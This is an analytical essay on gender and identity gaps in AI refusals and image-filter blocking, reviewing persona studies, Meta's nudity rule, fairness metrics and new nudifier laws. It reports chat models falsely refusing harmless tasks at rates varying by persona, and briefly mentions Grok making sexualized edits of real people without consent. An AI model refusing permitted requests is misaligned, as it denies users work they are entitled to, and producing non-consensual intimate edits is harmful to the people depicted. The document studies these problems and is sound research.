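The reconstruction appears sound, because it reproduces the two large political gaps that Li and colleagues state in percentages. The same method gives a gap of about 14 percentage points between Asian-American and Hispanic users in refusals of requests for censored information, four times the gender gap. The gap between fans of two football teams was also larger than the gender gap, with GPT-3.5 refusing these requests from Los Angeles Chargers fans 5 points more often than from Philadelphia Eagles fans.

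The gap for censored information could come from the particular biographies used rather than from gender. When the researchers compared two sets of five biographies written for the same ethnic group, the results for these requests differed significantly between the sets. The female biographies also stated the user's gender ("as a woman"), while the male ones did not, so the test compared users who stated their gender with users who left it to be inferred.

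The result for right-wing arguments is more reliable, because refusal rates on political requests did not differ significantly between biographies for the same group. The likely explanation is that GPT-3.5 treated women as more liberal than men. It tended to refuse requests for arguments that the user would probably disagree with, and its pattern of refusals for women was closer to its pattern for declared liberals.

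The gaps would probably be smaller in everyday use, because Li and colleagues kept only requests that GPT-3.5 had refused for some users but not others in a trial. As in Rozado's test of a text filter, the gap could mean that the model refuses women too often or men too rarely, depending on whether the policy forbids answering requests such as how people cheat on tests.

These results all come from one model, now several generations old. They are useful mainly for showing that a chat model's refusals can depend on who seems to be asking.

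### A persona who is not asking

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues ran a much larger test and found almost no difference between women and men. They used 15 personas, 16 open models and nine wordings for each of three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, and how offensive a text is. All three tasks are harmless, so the researchers counted every refusal as false.

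| Persona | Average false refusals |
|---|---|
| Man | 4.32% |
| Woman | 4.53% |
| Transgender man | 8.28% |
| Transgender woman | 8.43% |
| White person | 12.34% |
| Black person | 14.67% |

The gap between women and men is about one extra refusal per 480 requests. The choice of model and task mattered far more. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.4% on the logic task to 14.7% on the offensiveness-rating task, where rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 87%. The researchers also calculated how much knowing each factor changes the expected refusal rate. The model changed it most, followed by the task, the persona and then the wording.

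However, the persona in this study is a third person whose opinion the model has to predict, not the person making the request. A typical prompt asks, "Would a woman classify the following text as" one label or another. The model may decline in order to avoid generalising about a group, which could plausibly explain the high refusal rates for both Black and White people. The models may treat a request to speak for "a man" or "a woman" as less sensitive. The study is good evidence that the word "woman" did not set off refusals in these models, but weaker evidence about how they would treat a woman who asks for something herself.

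### How the sampling worked

Fifteen personas and nine wordings give 135 versions of every text. With about 12,700 texts, a complete test would have taken 1.7 million prompts for each model. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used Monte Carlo sampling instead, which means estimating a quantity from random draws:

1. Take a text, for example a comment that the model has to rate for offensiveness.
2. Draw ten combinations of persona and wording at random, and write a prompt for each.
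3. Repeat for every text, which gives about 127,000 prompts, and send the same prompts to all 16 models.
4. Average the refusals for each persona over whatever texts and wordings it happened to get.

This takes about 7% of the resources needed for the complete test. Each persona appeared in roughly 8,000 to 9,000 prompts per model, so the prompts sampled for women and men should have similar mixes of texts and wordings.

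The saving leaves few matched pairs. For any one text, the chance that the ten draws include both "man" and "woman" in the same wording is only about 1 in 22, so the comparison relies on averages over different prompts and loses the advantage of a paired test. That is a sensible trade-off for ranking many influences at once, but an auditor interested only in women and men would do better to send both versions of every text.

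How the researchers counted refusals is a bigger concern. They searched for set phrases at the start of each reply and did not check the results by hand. Their list includes "no," and "no.", and many of their prompts begin with "Would a woman classify...". A reply such as "No, she would not find this offensive" answers the question but counts as a refusal. The researchers expected any missed refusals to be spread fairly evenly over the personas, which is plausible but untested. If models answer "no" more often for some personas than for others, the counting method produces part of the reported gaps.

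The averages also mostly describe old models. The two Llama 2 models, from 2023, account for 70% of the refusals on the offensiveness task. Six of the 16 models refused less than 0.5% of the time on that task, so any gap between women and men in those models could only be very small. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and none was a commercial chatbot with separate filters.

### Transgender and non-binary users

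The higher rates for transgender personas are consistent with a study of a commercial model. In *Refusal as Silence* (*New Media and Society*, 2026), Luo, Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could process images, to classify the people in pictures as male or female, and changed only the user's stated identity. GPT-4V refused significantly more often when the user identified as transgender or non-binary, although the task was harmless.

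This task may have exaggerated the effect. A model could needlessly refuse to sort people into two genders to avoid offending a user who has just said they are non-binary, but it might still answer the same user's request for a recipe. The finding may also be exploratory, because the preprint, *A Sociotechnical Lens for Evaluating Computer Vision Models* (2024), set out to test how a user's persona affects the detection of gender and emotion in images and may not have been designed to measure refusals.

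Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found a similar pattern using a different method. Their statistical model compared each persona with an atheist persona, adjusting for task, wording and language model. The odds of a refusal were 3.7 to 3.9 times as high for transgender personas, about twice as high for a non-binary person, and about the same for women and men. Qwen 1.5 32B, a Chinese open model, refused most often for non-binary people (16.3%).

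Newer tests about mental health found little or no such gap. In *CompAIssionate Other* (2026), Goel, Nguyen and colleagues added a sentence such as "I'm trans", "I'm cisgender" or "I'm a teacher" to the start of each of 1,307 social media posts about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or distress. Six models, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, refused majority and marginalised users at relatively similar rates when the posts expressed suicidal thoughts. The study defined refusal broadly, including generic reassurance. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) found no refusals, whether or not the user disclosed an identity.

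The replies still differed. Several of the models Goel and colleagues tested attributed the user's distress to presumed hardship linked to their identity, even though the post made no such connection, and they did so more often for marginalised users. In *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, a user who identified herself as a lesbian woman asked how to help her severely depressed daughter. The model asked her to clarify, but it did not do so when the same question came without that disclosure.

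### What OpenAI measured with user names

OpenAI is much better placed than outsiders to determine whether refusals differ between women and men, because it has real requests. Eloundou and colleagues used 1.1 million prompts from paying ChatGPT users and generated new replies as if each user had a typically female or male name. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

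The paper lists refusal rates among its measures and says the researchers checked separately for differences across tasks, but it publishes no refusal rates for female and male names. It does report that the quality of GPT-4o mini's replies did not differ significantly by gender, and that harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of the pairs of replies to random prompts. Neither result shows how often the model refused, because the researchers excluded refusals from the ordinary analysis.

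They had good reason to do so. ChatGPT sometimes refused a request under one name and answered it under another by chance, and the model that graded the replies tended to label this a harmful bias even when the overall refusal rates were equal. If 1% of replies are refusals and 0.1% of pairs contain a stereotype, the random differences in refusals hide the stereotypes.

The study's 100,000 random prompts, with one reply per gender to each, would have been enough to detect a gender gap in refusal rates of about an eighth of a percentage point, assuming an overall refusal rate of 1%. OpenAI could publish the refusal rate for each gender without revealing anything about individual users.

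### Models from 2026, with and without memory

The most recent test that includes the user's gender is *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026). It combined ideology, race, gender, age and education into 2,700 user profiles and asked models to rate their own position on political issues such as abortion and immigration.

| Model | Refused overall | Effect of the user's attributes |
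|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.4% | No attribute shifted refusals by 5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.4% | No attribute shifted refusals by 5 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.9% | Ideology had the widest effect, 14 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.8% | Ideology 10 points; gender, age and education 2 to 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | Race 17 points; gender, age and education 2 to 6 |

Political identity affected refusals more than gender did, as it had for GPT-3.5. But a 5-point cut-off can miss large relative differences in a model that seldom refuses. GPT-6 Luna would pass if it refused 1.4% of women and 3.4% of men, even though it would be refusing men more than twice as often. Refusals to take sides on abortion are also not necessarily errors, because the developer may have intended them.

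Giving the model any identity can change its refusals, so tests need a baseline without one. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) tested models that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Adding a short user biography tended to raise refusals of harmful tasks, and for several models it also raised refusals of harmless ones. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reran classic psychology experiments on AI agents and found that either of two personas sharply reduced refusals. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 used more stock refusal phrases without a biography but did not refuse more often overall. Without a baseline, an auditor who finds equal refusal rates for women and men can't tell whether the model ignored gender or became equally cautious with both.

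The requester's identity may also matter only in combination with the identity of the people the request is about. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) compared joke requests that did and did not state who was telling the joke. Claude refused jokes about bisexual people 20 percentage points more often when the speaker was straight. When the speaker was blind, refusals fell by 15.6 points. A man and a woman who ask for the same joke about women could well get different answers, and an average over all subjects could hide this.

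For ordinary users, memory is now the most important route by which gender could affect refusals, and the least tested. According to the help pages reproduced in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), ChatGPT may save details without being asked, although OpenAI has trained it not to do this with sensitive information. A first name or a remark about a husband could still reveal the user's gender. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) scored bias by gender in models with long-term memory, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, but these scores don't measure refusal rates. There seems to be no published test that stores the user's gender in a 2026 model's memory and compares refusals for women and men.

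Such a test would have to run in the app because, according to Eloundou and colleagues, developers could not fully reproduce ChatGPT's memory through its programming interface. An auditor could set up accounts whose only saved memory is "User is a woman", "User is a man" or, as a neutral baseline, "User lives in Canada". Each account would send the same borderline requests, some about women and some about men, in fresh chats. A second set of accounts with reworded memories, such as "User is female", would show how much of any gap comes from the memory's wording.

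## When is a different result for men and women justified?

If a filter treats closely matching pictures of a man and a woman differently, that is a mistake when the written rule is neutral. If the rule itself names gender, the question is whether the rule is fair. Sexual image abuse mostly targets women, and people disagree about whether this justifies stricter filters for pictures of women. The most convincing view is that consent and context should decide, but this is also the hardest to build into a filter.

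### Rules that name gender

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has a rule of this kind. As of October 2026, its *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* policy bans "visible female nipples" in photographs and AI-generated images, but not male ones. The policy makes exceptions for breastfeeding and protest. It allows medical pictures with a warning label, and pictures related to gender confirmation surgery with a label if they are shown only to adults.

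An audit can separate the effect of such a rule from the effect of errors. Suppose an auditor tests 100 matched pairs, 10 topless and 90 in ordinary swimwear, which the policy allows for both men and women. The filter blocks all 10 topless women and none of the topless men. It also blocks 9 of the women and 3 of the men in swimwear. In total it blocks 19% of the women and 3% of the men, a gap of 16 percentage points. The rule accounts for 10 of those points and errors for the other 6. Retraining the filter could remove the gap caused by errors, but removing the rest would require changing the policy.

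### The Oversight Board's decision and Meta's response

The Oversight Board, which can overturn Meta's moderation decisions, ruled in *Gender identity and nudity* (January 2023) on two Instagram posts by an American couple who identify as transgender and non-binary. The pictures showed one or both of them bare-chested, with their nipples covered by tape or hands. The couple were raising money for one partner's "top surgery", an operation to create a flatter chest. Meta removed both posts for sexual solicitation and acknowledged the mistake only after the Board had taken up the cases.

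An automated system can contribute to a wrong removal without making the final decision. Meta's systems sent the second post to human reviewers three times. Reviewers found nothing wrong the first two times but removed it the third time. If each review had a 5% chance of ending in a wrong removal, the chance over three reviews would be about 14%. So a classifier that flags one group's harmless pictures more often will cause more wrong removals for that group, even if the human reviewers treat everyone alike.

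The Board called Meta's nudity rule unworkable. Moderators had to judge a person's sex from a picture, look for signs of gender identity in the text, and sometimes check for surgical scars. When they were unsure, Meta told them to apply the stricter rule for women. Meta would ban a picture of bare nipples posted by a cisgender woman but allow the same picture from someone who identified as non-binary.

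The decision cites two figures on wrong removals. Meta reported that from April to June 2022 it restored 21% of the Instagram posts whose removal for nudity or sexual activity users had appealed. A study by Witt, Suzor and Huggins found that up to 22% of the pictures of women's bodies that Instagram had removed were apparent false positives. The Board gave no matching figures for men, so these numbers are better evidence of over-blocking than of a gender gap.

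The Board recommended clear criteria that do not discriminate by sex or gender, but its members disagreed about what this required. Some wanted a nudity policy that made no distinction between the sexes. Others agreed in principle but doubted that Meta could stop people from sharing intimate pictures without consent unless its nudity rule took gender into account. A third group thought that human rights law allows such distinctions and that a neutral policy could cause harm.

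Meta said it would implement the recommendation "in part", according to its case page, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing A Photo* (last updated June 2023). The Board had asked for a full human rights assessment with wide outside consultation, but Meta promised only a focused internal review. It argued that allowing all nudity for all genders would endanger people's privacy and dignity, including through intimate pictures shared without consent. It added that the harm might be worst for women and for people who are non-binary or do not conform to gender norms.

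Meta has a point that a blanket ban removes abusive pictures even when nobody can tell whether the person in them agreed. But Meta could have a gender-neutral policy without allowing all nudity, either by banning everyone's nipples or by using the milder measures the Board suggested, such as warning screens and age limits. Meta's response includes no data on how much abuse the rule prevents, and the rule still singled out women more than three years later.

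### Three positions and two cases

Two cases help compare the main positions on unequal results. In one, a user asks an image generator for a picture of an invented adult at the beach in ordinary swimwear. In the other, a user uploads a photograph of a real adult and asks the generator to undress that person, who has not agreed to this.

| Position | Harmless swimwear picture | Unwanted edit of a real photograph |
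|---|---|---|
| Swapping gender should never change the result | Treat the man and the woman alike | Treat the man and the woman alike |
| Women need stricter protection | Accept some extra blocking of women's pictures | Block edits of women most strictly |
| Consent and context should decide | Allow both, because no real person is exposed | Block both |

### Should swapping gender ever change the result?

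The best argument for identical results is that everyone deserves to be judged by the same standard. An auditor can also test this without settling any arguments about society. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give a formal version for text. A classifier is fair in this sense if, for every text and every version of it with the group swapped:

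*|score of the original − score of the swapped version| ≤ a small tolerance*

One of their classifiers wrongly gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic, while it gave "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Toxic here means rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion.

Swapping one group for another in a sentence can change what it means or how much harm it does. Garg and colleagues call such pairs "asymmetric counterfactuals" and give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People often use "gay" as an insult but rarely use "straight" as one, so a higher toxicity score for the first sentence is reasonable. Similarly, "She belongs in the kitchen" repeats an old argument for keeping women out of public life, while "He belongs in the kitchen" may just be about a chef. A filter that had to give both sentences the same score would either miss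 the sexist remark or flag the harmless one.

Garg and colleagues tried three ways to make a classifier less sensitive to such swaps:

- Blindness replaces every group word with the same neutral marker. Swapping one word for another then can't change the score, but the classifier can no longer tell "That's so gay" from "That's so straight". It may also still react to related words. A filter that never sees the word "woman" can react to "bikini".
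- Counterfactual augmentation adds swapped copies of the training texts and gives each copy the original's label. For an asymmetric pair, that label may be wrong.
- Counterfactual logit pairing adds a penalty during training whenever a text and its swapped copy get different scores. Developers can choose the size of the penalty and leave out asymmetric pairs.

Blindness and logit pairing reduced the problem without lowering the classifier's overall accuracy, but their effects on differences in error rates between groups varied.

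To avoid most asymmetric pairs, Garg and colleagues focused on comments that people had labeled non-toxic, and in one variant applied the penalty only to those. They reasoned that most swapped versions of a harmless comment will also be harmless. If a comment attacks a group through a stereotype, swapping in another group may remove the attack. An auditor of safety filters could likewise require equal results for pairs where the policy allows both versions, and have people check the rest.

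The swimwear pair passes this check, so the filter should treat the man and the woman alike. In the other case, swapping the person's gender might change how badly the edit hurts them, but not whether they agreed to it. Identical results don't show that a filter is right, because a generator that undressed every man and woman on request would pass the swap test, and so would one that blocked all swimwear. A swap test can reveal unequal treatment, but not which result is right.

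### Do women need stricter protection?

Sexual image abuse affects women far more than men. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) puts the share of AI-made pornographic videos that target women at 99%. The Oversight Board, citing a United Nations expert's report, puts women at 90% of the victims of intimate pictures shared without consent. The harm can be severe. Euronews (2026) cites a study that linked threats to post sexual images without consent to higher odds of suicide plans, suicide attempts and self-harm.

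These facts support a serious argument for different thresholds. Suppose a filter estimates the probability that a picture is abusive. Blocking does less expected harm than showing the picture when:

*probability of abuse > cost of a wrong block ÷ (cost of a wrong block + cost of a miss)*

If showing an abusive picture is four times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless one, the filter should block any picture whose chance of being abusive is above 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. If abusive pictures of women spread further or lead to more harassment, showing one might be nine times as bad as a wrong block, and the threshold for pictures of women would be 10%. The filter should then block a picture of a woman that has a 15% chance of being abusive but show a picture of a man that has the same chance.

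The share of victims who are women doesn't by itself justify a lower threshold for women. If 99 of 100 victims are women, a neutral filter that catches 80% of abusive edits will protect about 79 women and one man. A lower threshold is justified only if there is evidence that a missed picture harms a woman more than a man, and that this difference outweighs the harm from the extra wrong blocks. Those blocks mostly affect women, including swimmers, models and patients whose harmless pictures are removed. Separate thresholds also require the filter to estimate everyone's gender.

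Stricter filters may not catch the right content either, because a lower threshold can't do much about abuse that a classifier doesn't detect. Golunova (2025), in *A Misogynistic Glitch?*, argues that automated moderation fails to deal properly with misogyny and gender-based violence, and often restricts women's lawful replies to them.

The argument for stricter treatment of the swimwear picture is weak because the woman is invented and no real person is exposed. Some filters receive only the finished picture, so they can't distinguish an invented woman from a real one whose photograph someone has edited. But a generator usually has the request too, and can check whether the user uploaded a photograph.

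Unwanted edits are a much better reason to be strict, but a rule that treats men and women the same can be just as strict. If a company could thoroughly check only some edits, it could reasonably start with those of women. It would still owe men the protection its policy promises, and Grok's edits of male reporters show that men need it too.

### Should consent and context decide?

Sexualized pictures of real people are wrong mainly because the person did not agree to them. On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger and colleagues report that a few days later, a woman demanded the deletion of a sexualized picture of herself, writing, "I didn't give you my permission". Musk chose to share his picture, while the woman had not agreed to hers, and that difference would matter just as much if their genders were reversed.

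A rule based on consent gives sensible results in both cases and doesn't depend on anyone's gender. The generator can draw the swimwear picture because it shows nobody real, but should refuse the edit because it exposes a real person who has not agreed.

But a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented. A user can upload a photograph of a colleague and claim to be that colleague. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher whom Soares interviewed, argues that whoever creates or shares the picture should have to prove consent, so that victims don't have to prove they never gave it. As a precaution, an image generator could refuse every request to undress a person in an uploaded photograph unless it had verified that person's identity and consent. This would block some adults who want such pictures of themselves, but the rule would apply equally to men and women.

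Context also affects what counts as intimate. Semenzin mentions AI-generated pictures of Muslim women without their hijabs, which some women may experience as a serious violation of privacy even though nothing in the picture is sexual. The nearest equivalent edit for a man, removing his hat, rarely does comparable harm. So a rule that considers context can justify different results for men and women, as long as the difference in harm explains them.

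Some of the Oversight Board's members doubted that Meta could protect people from such abuse without a gendered nudity rule. That doubt is reasonable for a social network, which often receives only a finished picture from a stranger. It applies less to an image generator, which receives the original photograph and the requested change. Before it draws anything, the generator can check whether the change would expose more of a real person's body.

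### Why fairness measures conflict

Even people who agree on the rule may disagree about whether a filter applies it fairly, because several reasonable measures of fairness can't all hold at once. Here are invented results for 1,000 images of women and 1,000 of men:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Images that break the rule | 100 | 20 |
| Forbidden images caught | 80 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Allowed images wrongly flagged | 20 of 900 (2.2%) | 4 of 980 (0.4%) |
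| Flags that are right | 80 of 100 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

The filter catches the same share of forbidden images in both groups and its flags are equally reliable, so the company can call it fair. But a woman's allowed image is more than five times as likely to be blocked as a man's, so a woman can call the filter unfair.

The three rates are linked:

*false positive rate = share caught × (forbidden images ÷ allowed images) × (wrong flags ÷ right flags)*

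For women this is 0.8 × (100 ÷ 900) × (20 ÷ 80) = 2.2%, and for men it is 0.8 × (20 ÷ 980) × (4 ÷ 16) = 0.4%. The share caught and the ratio of wrong to right flags are the same for both. Only the ratio of forbidden to allowed images differs, so the false positive rates must differ too. Making them equal means changing something else:

| Change | Allowed images wrongly flagged (women / men) | Forbidden images caught (women / men) | Flags that are right (women / men) |
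|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% / 0.4% | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% |
| Wrongly flag more men | 2.2% / 2.2% | 80% / 80% | 80% / 42% |
| Make fewer errors on women's allowed images | 0.4% / 0.4% | 80% / 80% | 95% / 80% |
| Flag far fewer women | 0.4% / 0.4% | 16% / 80% | 80% / 80% |

Wrongly flagging more images of men would not help women, and it would block about 22 allowed images of men instead of 4. Most flags on men's images would then be wrong. Flagging far fewer images of women keeps flags equally reliable for men and women, but the filter would miss 84 of the 100 forbidden images of women. The best option is to make fewer errors on women's allowed images, although a flag would then be more reliable for a woman's image than for a man's. This requires a better classifier, not just a different threshold.

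All three measures can be equal for men and women only if images of each break the rule equally often, apart from extreme cases such as a filter that never flags an allowed image. Developers of an image generator can reduce the conflict between the measures by making it produce fewer forbidden pictures of women.

If the policy allows a woman's swimwear picture, the filter was wrong to block it, no matter how many other pictures of women break the rule. A filter also doesn't have to give allowed pictures of women higher scores just because a larger share of women's pictures is forbidden. If it scored allowed pictures of men and women alike, a single threshold would wrongly flag the same share of each.

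Group rates can also hide unequal treatment of similar pictures. Garg and colleagues point out that a classifier can have equal error rates for two groups and still fail the swap test completely. Suppose that all the women in a test set are at the beach and all the men are at the gym, and the filter handles every picture correctly. It might still block a woman at the gym, but the test set has no such picture. Conversely, a filter that ignores gender could have a higher error rate for women if it makes many mistakes on beach pictures and most of those show women. An audit therefore needs both matched pairs and error rates on realistic pictures.

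### Do the new laws protect men and women equally?

An EU ban on AI systems that create sexual or intimate pictures of real people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. It protects any "identifiable natural person", according to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Consent must be explicit and specific to the picture. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

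The ban covers apps built for undressing people. It also covers a general image generator if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. An edit counts as manipulation only if it increases the exposure of intimate parts or changes the nature of any sexual activity shown. This rule is close to the exposure test above.

The law protects people of any gender, but it treats breasts as intimate only when they are female. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, quotes an agreed explanatory passage that lists the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and "exposed female breasts". A fake picture of a topless woman therefore falls under the ban, while one of a topless man probably doesn't unless it shows sexual activity. Many fake bikini pictures like those Grok made in January 2026 may also fall outside the ban, whatever the person's gender.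 Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027.

American law draws a similar line. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime, under certain conditions, to publish intimate pictures of an "identifiable individual" without consent, including realistic AI fakes. It takes its definition of an intimate picture from the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, which lists the uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus and "post-pubescent female nipple". The Act protects both men and women, but a bare chest counts as intimate only if it is female. Online platforms must remove an intimate picture published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request, but the Act does not require image generators to refuse to make one.

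Both laws mainly address weak protection. In the EU, a company risks a large fine if its safeguards are too weak, but the ban sets no penalty for blocking harmless pictures. The American law shields platforms that remove an apparently unlawful picture in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful. Companies therefore have a reason to make their filters strict. If their classifiers flag women's harmless pictures more often than men's, most of the additional harmless pictures that strict filters block will be women's.

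### What discrimination law says about filters

International human rights law forbids sex discrimination in general terms but barely addresses filters. The Oversight Board relied on two treaties. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a distinction based on sex is not discrimination if it rests on "reasonable and objective criteria" and serves a legitimate aim. The Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women covers distinctions based on sex that have the "effect or purpose" of impairing women's rights, so discrimination doesn't have to be intentional.

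A rule against female nipples might or might not pass the Covenant's test, and the Board's members disagreed about it. An unexplained difference under a neutral rule would be much harder to defend, because the company couldn't point to any criterion in its policy that required it. But these treaties bind states, and the Board applied them to companies through voluntary United Nations principles, which Meta has committed to following. The Board also noted that international human rights bodies had not addressed whether allowing or banning consensual adult nudity could be discriminatory.

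National laws against sex discrimination in services might also apply to an image generator, depending on the country and on whether its courts treat a blocked picture as a refusal of service.
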